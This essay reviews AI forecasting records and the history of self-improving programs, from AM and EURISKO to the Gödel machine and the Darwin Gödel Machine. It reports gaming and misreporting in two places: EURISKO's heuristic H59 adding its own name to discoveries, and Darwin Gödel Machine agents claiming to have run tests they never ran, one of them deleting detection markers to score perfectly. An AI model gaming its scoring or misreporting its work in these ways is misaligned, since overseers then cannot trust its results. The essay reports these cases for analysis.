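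Revenue was the biggest financial surprise, at nearly twice the forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue also grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year, while many forecasters expected it to double or triple. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion. One participant, who scored their own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, and noted that this was the opposite of the conventional wisdom.

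### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some well-known people expected far more AI progress in 2025 than there was. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, grades his claim as mostly false. Another forecaster in the collection gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, open problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize, but no such model did.

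The most detailed of the fast forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, an AI company fully automates coding early in 2027, and its AI systems then speed up research so much that the company reaches superintelligence within the year. This timeline was close to what most of the authors considered the most likely date, but it was faster than their median forecasts, so a modest delay would not show that they had been wrong about the timing.

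Early in 2026, AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and reported that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In the scenario, the period of rapid improvement begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. That corresponds to a difficulty gap of 1/0.65, or about 1.5.

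The 65% figure is an average across categories such as compute and revenue. A plain average of the 15 separate predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 are about compute. The result for time horizons depends heavily on the baseline. Horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

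The individual results are also mixed. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario did badly on uplift, meaning how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI help. One of its authors explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so they had overestimated how useful AI already was more than how quickly it would become more useful.

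Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025. By the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in about three months. The update defines that milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved the dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also admitted that time horizons had been a weak basis for their model, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

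The largest change came in November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at under 50%, and thinks many forecasters were only catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier.

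So within a year the same scenario looked about 50% too fast on a broad average and five months too slow on one important measure. These results cover different quantities and periods, so they are compatible, but they show that a single early grading is a poor guide to the final gap. If progress compounds, a small change in the estimated growth rate moves the predicted date a lot. For example, five doublings take 20 months at four months each and 35 months at seven.

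### What researchers expect from automated AI research

Surveys that ask only for dates leave out the reasons behind the answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer requires people. They then asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?"

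Seventeen participants described much the same route, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said that AI systems can already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. One researcher at a company thought improvement would speed up sharply once a model could reliably judge its own answers, because human time would no longer limit it.

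Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Most of these researchers therefore held some version of the view that AI will automate AI research, while doubting that explosive growth will follow.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, through the kind of steady improvements they were already making. Academics more often thought it needed conceptual breakthroughs. A PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field, since even experts can't recognise such an idea in advance. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

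The participants also had theories about why the groups disagree. Company researchers said they had watched up close as one objection to AI progress after another failed. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said colleagues might dismiss anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion as a crackpot. Others pointed out that people who already believe tend to join the companies, and that companies dependent on investors have reasons to exaggerate. It is hard to tell whether the company researchers' views reflect inside knowledge or self-selection, as with the older forecasts by people who worked on general intelligence.

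We can't tell from 25 interviews how common any of these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and used an AI system to sort the answers for their charts. The interviews are better evidence about which steps researchers expect to be difficult.

### Why tests and practical effects give different errors

In a popular summary of recent progress, quoted by Epoch AI, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel says that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predict. The record since 2024 only partly supports this. Benchmark forecasts have been too low, about right or too high, depending on the survey. Revenue, a fair measure of how useful customers find AI, grew faster than even the optimists expected. Uplift and public concern fit his summary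 better.

It makes sense that test results and practical effects differ. When a computer can mark the answer, developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts, and the model can check its own work and try again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) says its author had expected time horizons on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tests. They now seem to be about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, horizons are only a third to a half as long as on METR's tests.

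A model with a time horizon of ten hours on METR's tests, for example, would have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and three to five hours on ordinary work at an AI company. Someone who forecasts from ordinary work would greatly underestimate the benchmark results. Concluding from a 200-hour project that the AI can do most of a researcher's job would overestimate its horizon on ordinary work by a factor of 40 to 60.

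Practical effects also depend on the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI doubles the speed of coding, the researcher does the same work in three quarters of the time and is only a third more productive. Even instant coding would at most double output. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2, but the AI Futures Project thinks the effect on AI research as a whole must be much lower, because experiments still need compute.

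These errors have different implications for how hard self-improvement is. AI passed the LiveCodeBench Pro Hard coding test years early, so experts had overestimated how hard that kind of task was, and its difficulty gap is close to zero. This lowers the estimated difficulty of building an unaided AI researcher only to the extent that research resembles a programming contest. When uplift is lower than expected, more work remains between a capable model and an automated research staff than forecasters had thought, and the gap for that part is above 1. The revenue error is harder to interpret. Customers found AI valuable sooner than people expected, and their spending pays for more compute and more researchers, but most of them are not using AI to improve AI.

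These errors provide little evidence about the second difficulty, which is keeping the improvement going once AI does the research. The *AI 2027* scenario predicts the acceleration itself, so its later dates, unlike benchmark forecasts, can be used to test that part of the argument.

People can also agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree largely over how much benchmark scores reflect real progress towards general AI. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate in their predictions for 2025 as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

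## Programs built to improve themselves and where they stopped

Programs built to improve themselves are stronger and more direct evidence than forecasts about whether such a program will keep improving, because we can see how far each one got. Most made quick gains and then stopped. The reasons they stopped matter as much as the number of failures, since a limit in one program's design may not affect the next.

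### AM's early success

In the mid-1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that looked for interesting concepts in elementary mathematics. He looks back on it in *EURISKO* (1983). AM started with basic ideas about sets and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing what to explore and judging whether a result is interesting. It went from sets to arithmetic, and then to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew nearly all of its worthwhile discoveries, but Lenat hadn't put them into the program.

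AM could add new concepts, but it couldn't change its heuristics. Each concept contained a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of it. The code for "set of sets" checked that something was a set whose elements were all sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in that code, it got a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept.

Lenat later decided AM's early success had been something of a fluke. LISP is closely tied to mathematics, so a small change to a short LISP program often produces another meaningful mathematical idea. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful. AM then needed new heuristics to guide its search through the new concepts, but it had no way to find them. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) also identifies this inability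 as AM's ultimate limitation.

### EURISKO and heuristics that alter heuristics

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts that other heuristics could edit. In 1976 this had looked like a simple extension of AM. Lenat reports that it "turned out to be much more difficult than was realized initially", and that the first successes took about six years. He doesn't say how long he had expected it to take, but if he had allowed one year, the difficulty gap would be about 6.

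The early attempts failed for the same reason AM had slowed down. A heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, each a large block of LISP that sometimes ran over a page. Edits to these blocks almost always produced useless rules. Lenat therefore split each heuristic into dozens of smaller fields with specific purposes. For example, many rules printed something at the end, so he created a separate field for final printing. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits started to produce sensible heuristics again. Lenat made many of these changes to the representation himself, although EURISKO also learned to propose new fields.

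One sequence shows how heuristics could alter each other:

1. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything with a record like that.
2. A further heuristic found that H12's test for when it might be relevant joined several conditions with "and", and replaced the "and" with "or".
3. The new version passed its own relevance test much more often, but was actually relevant no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it.
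4. EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, gave each of them only some chance of being followed, and recorded how they did. One that it kept was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, each about half a page long, along with a starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO changed the design, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules that guided later changes. After 1,300 hours of computing in total, its fleets had won two national tournaments. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, while most opponents had about 20 big ships.

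The organisers then changed the rules to remove the weaknesses EURISKO had exploited, and it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Some of its general heuristics from the first year still worked, including that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. This is the closest EURISKO came to getting better at improving, because what it learned in one search sped up the next.

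EURISKO had a lot of human help. Lenat went through the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. Many of its discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

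EURISKO did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggests that mathematicians may have left little for shallow methods to find, or that he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

EURISKO's attempts to change its own code were the most direct test of self-improvement, and they mostly failed. The program found that one LISP equality test could sometimes replace a slower one, and tried the substitution throughout its code. This occasionally helped, but most of the replacements introduced bugs. EURISKO could also edit the control loop that chose its tasks, but according to Lenat this "has always resulted in bugs".

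EURISKO's scoring caused a separate problem. Each heuristic had a worth of up to 1,000, and one of them, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics had access to all the code and could have altered any safeguard, he put a small part of the program off limits to them.

Little followed from either program. AM had seemed to promise super-intelligent machines, but Haase (1987) observes in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared. A paper from the University of Edinburgh describes AM's behaviour as difficult to replicate or extend. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure despite its novel results, because researchers hadn't done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.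 We therefore don't know how far EURISKO would have gone with more computing power, a different developer or better-chosen fields.

### The Gödel machine

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's design, the Gödel machine, avoids bad edits by requiring a proof before each one. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, its software, its environment and the utility it should maximise, and searches for a proof that a particular rewrite satisfies

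$$E[\text{utility} \mid \text{rewrite now}] > E[\text{utility} \mid \text{keep searching}]$$

Here E means the expected value. If the search finds a proof, the machine makes the change. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine won't make a change for a small gain now if waiting has a higher expected value. Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes globally optimal, relative to the machine's starting description.

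This guarantee is much stronger than a test score, but the proofs are extremely hard to find. Yampolskiy groups Gödel machines with brute-force searches through possible programs, and says such methods are not computationally feasible in practice. There are about 10³⁰ possible programs only 100 bits long, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. A Gödel machine can search more cleverly, but it still has to prove that a change will help in every situation its description covers, or at least on average across them.

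The description is itself an obstacle. A machine that fixes bugs in other people's software would need axioms about which bugs it will meet and how its edits affect them. Nobody can write such axioms for most real work. If the axioms are wrong, a valid proof can still lead to a harmful change.

Any such machine is also limited in what it can prove about itself. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), points to Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent and sufficiently expressive mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true. This is a problem for a machine that has to approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms, because accepting the successor's proofs as true means assuming that its own are. Under Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A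 machine can still prove useful facts about some programs, so neither theorem rules out self-improvement.

The Gödel machine has mostly remained a theoretical design, so it has no record of gains that could have levelled off. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) says that practical projects have given up the Gödel machine's guarantees and rely on statistical tests instead.

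### Programs that use language models

A language model can suggest edits that are much more likely to work than EURISKO's, because it has learned from huge amounts of human code. Programs built on this idea get changes from a model, run the results and keep the ones that score well.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program, the "improver", that takes another program and a way to score it, uses a language model to write new versions, and returns the best one. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs. The improver got better over several rounds with GPT-4, but got worse on average with the weaker GPT-3.5. The better versions used search methods such as genetic algorithms, which were already described in GPT-4's training data. Zelikman and colleagues don't consider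 this full recursive self-improvement because the language model itself never changed.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves programs that people give it. Its Gemini models suggest changes, a scoring program runs each candidate, and the best candidates become the starting points for more changes. One program it improved was a piece of low-level code used to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a feedback loop, but a slow one. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1%, and whether anyone could find that many depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

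The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from researchers at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and elsewhere, comes closer to the old idea of a program that edits itself. It is a coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, an agent from a growing archive rewrites its own code, and the new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. The archive also keeps weaker agents, because a version that scores badly may lead to a better one later. Over 80 rounds, the agents gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and began making several attempts at a task and comparing them.

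The table shows gains that the developers of these three systems reported. The Self-Taught Optimizer's gains are for tasks it had not used to improve itself.

| System and measure | Before | After | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer: logic problems (3SAT) | 21% | 75% | Language model and scoring |
| Self-Taught Optimizer: quadratic assignment, an optimisation problem | 21% | 22% | Language model and scoring |
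| AlphaEvolve: multiplications needed for two 4×4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 | Language models during a run, and scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: real software issues (SWE-bench) | 20.0% | 50.0% | Language model, scoring and archive rules |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: coding in several languages (Polyglot) | 14.2% | 30.7% | Language model, scoring and archive rules |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench is large, but it began with a deliberately simple agent. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% at the start of 2025 to 80.9% by the end. So the machine reproduced much of what human developers had already achieved in building agents, and most of the progress above 50% came from other sources, including better language models. This comparison is approximate because the evaluations differ in their details.

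Part of the gain may also come from drawing out abilities the model already had. If a model can fix half of a set of bugs but poor tools let it fix only a fifth, better tools can more than double its score without making the model more capable. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how much of the improvement in systems like these comes from this effect. If most of it does, the gains should stop once the tools no longer limit the model.

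The problem that H59 caused in EURISKO recurred in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some of its agents claimed to have run tests they had not run. When the researchers scored agents on avoiding such false claims, one removed the markers that the detection method relied on and got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers could catch this because they controlled the scoring and kept records of every change.

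### Successors that change more of the loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at producing improved agents. This is reasonable, since rewriting an agent is a coding task, but it isn't always true. For example, agent A might score 45% while its descendants average 40%, and agent B might score 40% while its descendants average 50%. A search that favours high scores will spend more time on A, even though B is the better starting point. The Huxley Gödel Machine, which followed in late 2025, estimates an agent's value from how well its descendants perform. Its developers reported that the resulting agent matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the test.

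Several successors from 2026 alter parts that earlier systems kept fixed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Red Queen Gödel Machine (Iacob and colleagues, 2026) changes its evaluators along with its agents. It holds the scoring steady for limited periods so that agents within a period can be compared. Comparing agents from different periods is harder, because one that scores 60% under a new evaluator isn't necessarily better than one that scored 55% under the old one. Another system, GENOME, applies evolutionary methods to small sets of extra weights attached to a language model, so it can change the model's behaviour directly and not only the code around it.

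Zhang and colleagues classify nearly all current systems as weak self-improvement, in which a program gets better within a fixed framework. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached strong self-improvement, in which the ability to improve keeps growing.

Their review also suggests that much of the improvement depends on the outside test. In Self-Refine, a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers, the gains stop after a few rounds. In other experiments, models without reliable outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Training on a model's own output also risks model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety in the original data. Programming suits self-improving systems partly because running the code provides outside feedback with little effort.

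### Why the improvement stops

Hall found a trade-off in the history of learning programs up to 2007. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area their designers had defined, and the general ones "learned" only when someone programmed them. One explanation is inductive bias, the set of assumptions a learner uses to generalise from examples. Strong assumptions make learning fast but restrict what a program can learn, while weak ones leave too many possibilities to search. AM's LISP code, for example, worked well for short mathematical definitions but badly for almost everything else.

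Hall also answers this problem with his argument about the scientific community, because a community can try many assumptions and keep those that fit. Since unlimited self-improvement would need many AIs at the level of research scientists, he expected any takeoff to be slower than people might imagine. By this reasoning, EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine were likely to plateau.

Yampolskiy collects many more possible limits. Some, such as the physical limits on computing, are too distant to explain any plateau so far. Others match what happened quite closely. A program that rewrites itself has to determine whether a change is an improvement, which is hard when one version is better at chess and another at poker. It may also have to test for intelligence above its own level. Nothing checks the parts of the program that make the final judgement, which is the weakness H59 exploited.

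Yampolskiy also worries about errors too small to notice that add up over many versions. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of adding a harmful bug that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such bug after 100 rewrites is about 63%. Better tests reduce the risk, and an archive of old versions allows a rollback if someone or something eventually detects the problem.

He also suggests a "Munchausen obstacle", that a system may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. As a system improves, its complexity may grow faster than its ability to understand itself. This is a serious problem for a program that has to redesign itself from first principles, but recent systems avoid it by trying changes and measuring the results. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved without understanding the language model inside them.

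Yampolskiy's more mathematical arguments prove less than they appear to. One of them counts anything a program could do after rewriting itself as something it can already do. In that argument, a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it. Yampolskiy reasons that the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn mathematics, because a student who eventually proves a theorem must have been able to prove it before the first lesson.

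He also cites a proof by Mahoney that the information in the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. You can reconstruct the millionth version from the first version, the instruction to run the process, and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write, so a million rounds of improvement add only about 20 bits of information. But this measures how short a description of the program could be, not how capable the program is. A chess program that starts with the rules and practises against itself gains very little information in this sense, yet can become far better at chess. The bound also holds only if no information comes in from outside, whereas an AI researcher can run experiments and read other people's work.

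### The proposed threshold of self-reference

Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on von Neumann's critical size for machines that build machines. Von Neumann showed that a machine can reproduce itself if it has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description of all three. The controller triggers the copier to duplicate the description. The constructor builds a new machine from one copy, and the other copy goes into that machine, so changes to the description can pass to later generations.

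Zhang and colleagues propose that the equivalent for self-improving AI is introspection, a program's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes. The mathematical basis is Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f produces from e. Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified program. The theorem guarantees that some program does all of this to its own code.

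This shows that such a program can exist, but not that its modifications will help. Whether they help depends on the evaluation step, where most of the practical difficulty lies. The threshold is a conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this kind of introspection. Zhang and colleagues argue that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", since they can report some things about themselves but lack complete access to their own workings.

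The conjecture could explain why current systems depend on outside tests, but so could simpler causes, such as unreliable self-evaluation. It is also less relevant to self-improvement in the broad sense, because human researchers have improved AI for decades without being able to simulate their own brains. An AI could do the same by experimenting on other models, even if it fell well short of complete introspection.

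### What repeated plateaus imply about the difficulty

People usually infer that if every attempt at unlimited self-improvement has stopped, the problem must be very hard. The standard reply is that the early programs had too little computing power and knowledge for their failures to be strong evidence of this. Both views can be partly right, because a failure is weaker evidence the more likely the program was to fail even if stronger systems could improve themselves.

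Suppose it is equally likely that self-improvement can continue once a system is strong enough and that it always stalls. If weak programs would stall 95% of the time in the first case and always in the second, ten failures by weak programs would raise the probability of the second case from 50% to only about 63%. If strong systems would stall just 30% of the time in the first case, two failures by strong systems would raise that probability from 50% to about 92%. These figures are invented, but they show why a long list of failures by weak programs can be less informative than one or two trials of strong systems.

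The early trials are also less independent than their number suggests. Lenat designed both AM and EURISKO and used many of the same ideas in each, so they probably shared the same weaknesses. EURISKO also had very little knowledge. Its description of Traveller was about 73 pages long, all typed in by hand. Lenat seems to have agreed that lack of knowledge was a problem, since in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to give computers a large store of common-sense knowledge.

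The history of automatic programming supports the reply more directly, because decades of failure turned out to reflect a lack of knowledge that machines later gained. In 2007, Hall described the field as one of AI's most poorly developed, and expected that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He reported the computer scientist Lou Steinberg's explanation that a useful description of a program is much simpler than the program, so a machine needs broad knowledge of the world to understand the description. Language models later acquired much of that knowledge from text, and programming became one of the things AI does best.

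Results since 2025 support the part of the reply about finding changes. EURISKO's edits to its own code mostly caused bugs, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits more than doubled its score. Both programs proposed changes, tested them and kept the useful ones, but one large difference is that the later program had a capable language model. The Self-Taught Optimizer provides a cleaner comparison because the same program improved with GPT-4 and got worse with GPT-3.5. This fits the idea that self-improvement works only above some level of ability, though that level may differ by task and may be far higher for AI research as a whole.

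The results don't show that strong systems can keep improving. Current programs have plenty of computing power and knowledge by the standards of 1983, but they still depend on scores that people define. Lenat noticed a version of this problem. A program that experiments in a simulator of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws, but it would never find Einstein's, because they aren't in the simulator. A coding agent that trains on a fixed set of bugs has a similar limit, because the score doesn't show what to improve next once the agent has fixed them all.

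A plateau on a fixed test is therefore hard to interpret. The program may be unable to improve further, the test may no longer be able to measure improvement, or the experiment may simply have run out of money. To tell these apart, researchers could give the final agent new tasks, replace its language model, or run the search for ten times as long. If the program starts improving again with a better model, the old model was the limit. If none of these changes helps, the plateau is stronger evidence that the method can't take the program any further.

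The reply also has a weakness, because if every failure shows only that the program wasn't strong enough, no failure could count against self-improvement. Anyone who uses the reply should say in advance how strong a system has to be for its failure to matter. Hall's standard was a community of AI research scientists. None of these programs comes near it, so their plateaus don't test his claim that such a community could keep improving.

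## Inferring the difficulty from brains, evolution and past progress

Some estimates of the difficulty start from things people can already observe, such as how far AI has come, how human brains evolved, or how much harder problems get as they grow. These estimates range from a few years to several centuries, mostly because they rest on different assumptions, which are easy to overlook.

### Hanson's estimate from distance covered

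Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, asked people with twenty years' experience in AI how far their subfield had moved towards human-level ability in that time. He started at a conference on probability in AI, his former area. The answers there roughly matched his guess of 5 to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. He kept adding answers from other subfields until 2017. He wanted people to judge each field as they had understood it twenty years earlier, because a field defined in hindsight would consist of whatever had worked.

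If progress continues at the same pace, the total time needed is

$$\text{total years} = \frac{20}{\text{fraction covered}}$$

An answer of 10% implies 200 years in total, and 5% implies 400. Since 20 of those years have passed, 180 to 380 remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists all the answers. The table shows some of them, with the further wait that each implies.

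| Respondent and subfield | Year asked | Progress in 20 years | Further years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
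| Henry Kautz, language | 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

The calculation assumes that researchers can measure the distance to human level. Cardie and Kautz both judged progress in language over mostly overlapping periods, but their estimates differed by a factor of two. The answers also depend heavily on how long the respondent has worked in the field. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolates Hanson's sample to a median of 372 years from 2020. The same method gives only 36 years for the machine learning researchers who answered a similar question in 2016. In the 2016 survey, the answers of researchers with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, while those of the eight with at least twenty years implied 142. Newer researchers may have seen only a recent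 period of fast progress, or they may overrate the progress they have seen.

It also assumes a constant pace, although 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating. The extrapolation can fail badly even when progress is regular, if that progress compounds. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every four years and human level is 1,024 times the starting point. After 20 years, ability has grown 32-fold, and an expert could truthfully say that the field has covered 3% of the distance. Hanson's formula then gives about 660 years in total, but ability reaches human level after 40.

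Computing power did compound over the period he asked about. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of what evolution implies about AI, estimate that ordinary computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, or about a thousand times more powerful in twenty years. If another 372 years of progress at the old pace also requires computing to grow at its old pace for that long, human-level AI would need about 10⁵⁵ times more computing power than researchers had, which is physically impossible. This comparison matters less if AI is short of ideas rather than computing power, but much of the progress since 2012 has come from training larger neural networks on more powerful computers.

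AI Impacts also had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If every subfield has to reach it, Husfeldt's answer implies a wait of thousands of years. For an AI that can do AI research, language and programming matter a lot and robotic grasping hardly at all. Large neural networks also improved many subfields at once, so the subfields turned out to be less separate than the method implies.

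Some of the answers already look much too low. Cardie's answer implied that language processing would reach human level around 2093, but chatbots roughly met the standard of Turing's imitation game in the mid-2020s. If that counts as human level, the remaining wait was about 12 years instead of 80, a difficulty gap of 0.15. Conversation is only part of language processing, so this is a lenient standard, but even a wait of 24 years would be far below the estimate. Dollar's answer has held up better, since robots still handle unfamiliar objects less reliably than people do.

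Hanson's method estimates how hard it is to build a capable system. It can't be used to predict whether an AI would then speed up AI research, because extrapolating at a constant pace assumes no such speedup. Hanson expects the two stages to be very different. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he later gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and argued that minds are far more complex than they feel from the inside. But he also expects that once factories can make AI workers, the economy could double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Most of that growth would come from making more workers, so it doesn't require each AI to design a better one.

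### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence through blind variation and selection, which suggests that producing it can't be extraordinarily hard. Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers also argued that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence, people probably can before long.

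Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of this argument. In one, evolution's success shows that the problem isn't too hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. This version needs independent evidence that engineers are good enough at finding such methods. In the other, engineers run an evolutionary process on fast computers, so the main question is how much computing power they would need.

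To estimate this, Shulman and Bostrom count neurons. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, the total is 10²⁴. Adding other animals brings it to about 10²⁵. Replaying a billion years of evolution in one year means running the simulation a billion times faster than real time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so the computer would need

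$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times 10^{3} = 10^{37} \text{ operations per second.}$$

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the neuron models are, though their own inputs seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶, and a century of growth at the usual rate would raise that only to about 10³¹.

Engineers could avoid much of this work. A lot of natural selection went into things other than intelligence, such as the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, skip mutations that are always fatal, and test their programs in simpler environments than the natural world. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, with no good way to tell which. The calculation therefore gives a very high upper limit on the computing power needed,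 but little indication of how far below that the real requirement is.

### Using brains to estimate a date

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar method to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Her Biological Anchors report combined several guesses about the computing needed to train such a system, most of them based on the human brain. One was based instead on all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³. She then estimated when researchers would have enough computing, allowing for better methods that reduce the amount needed, and got a date in the 2050s.

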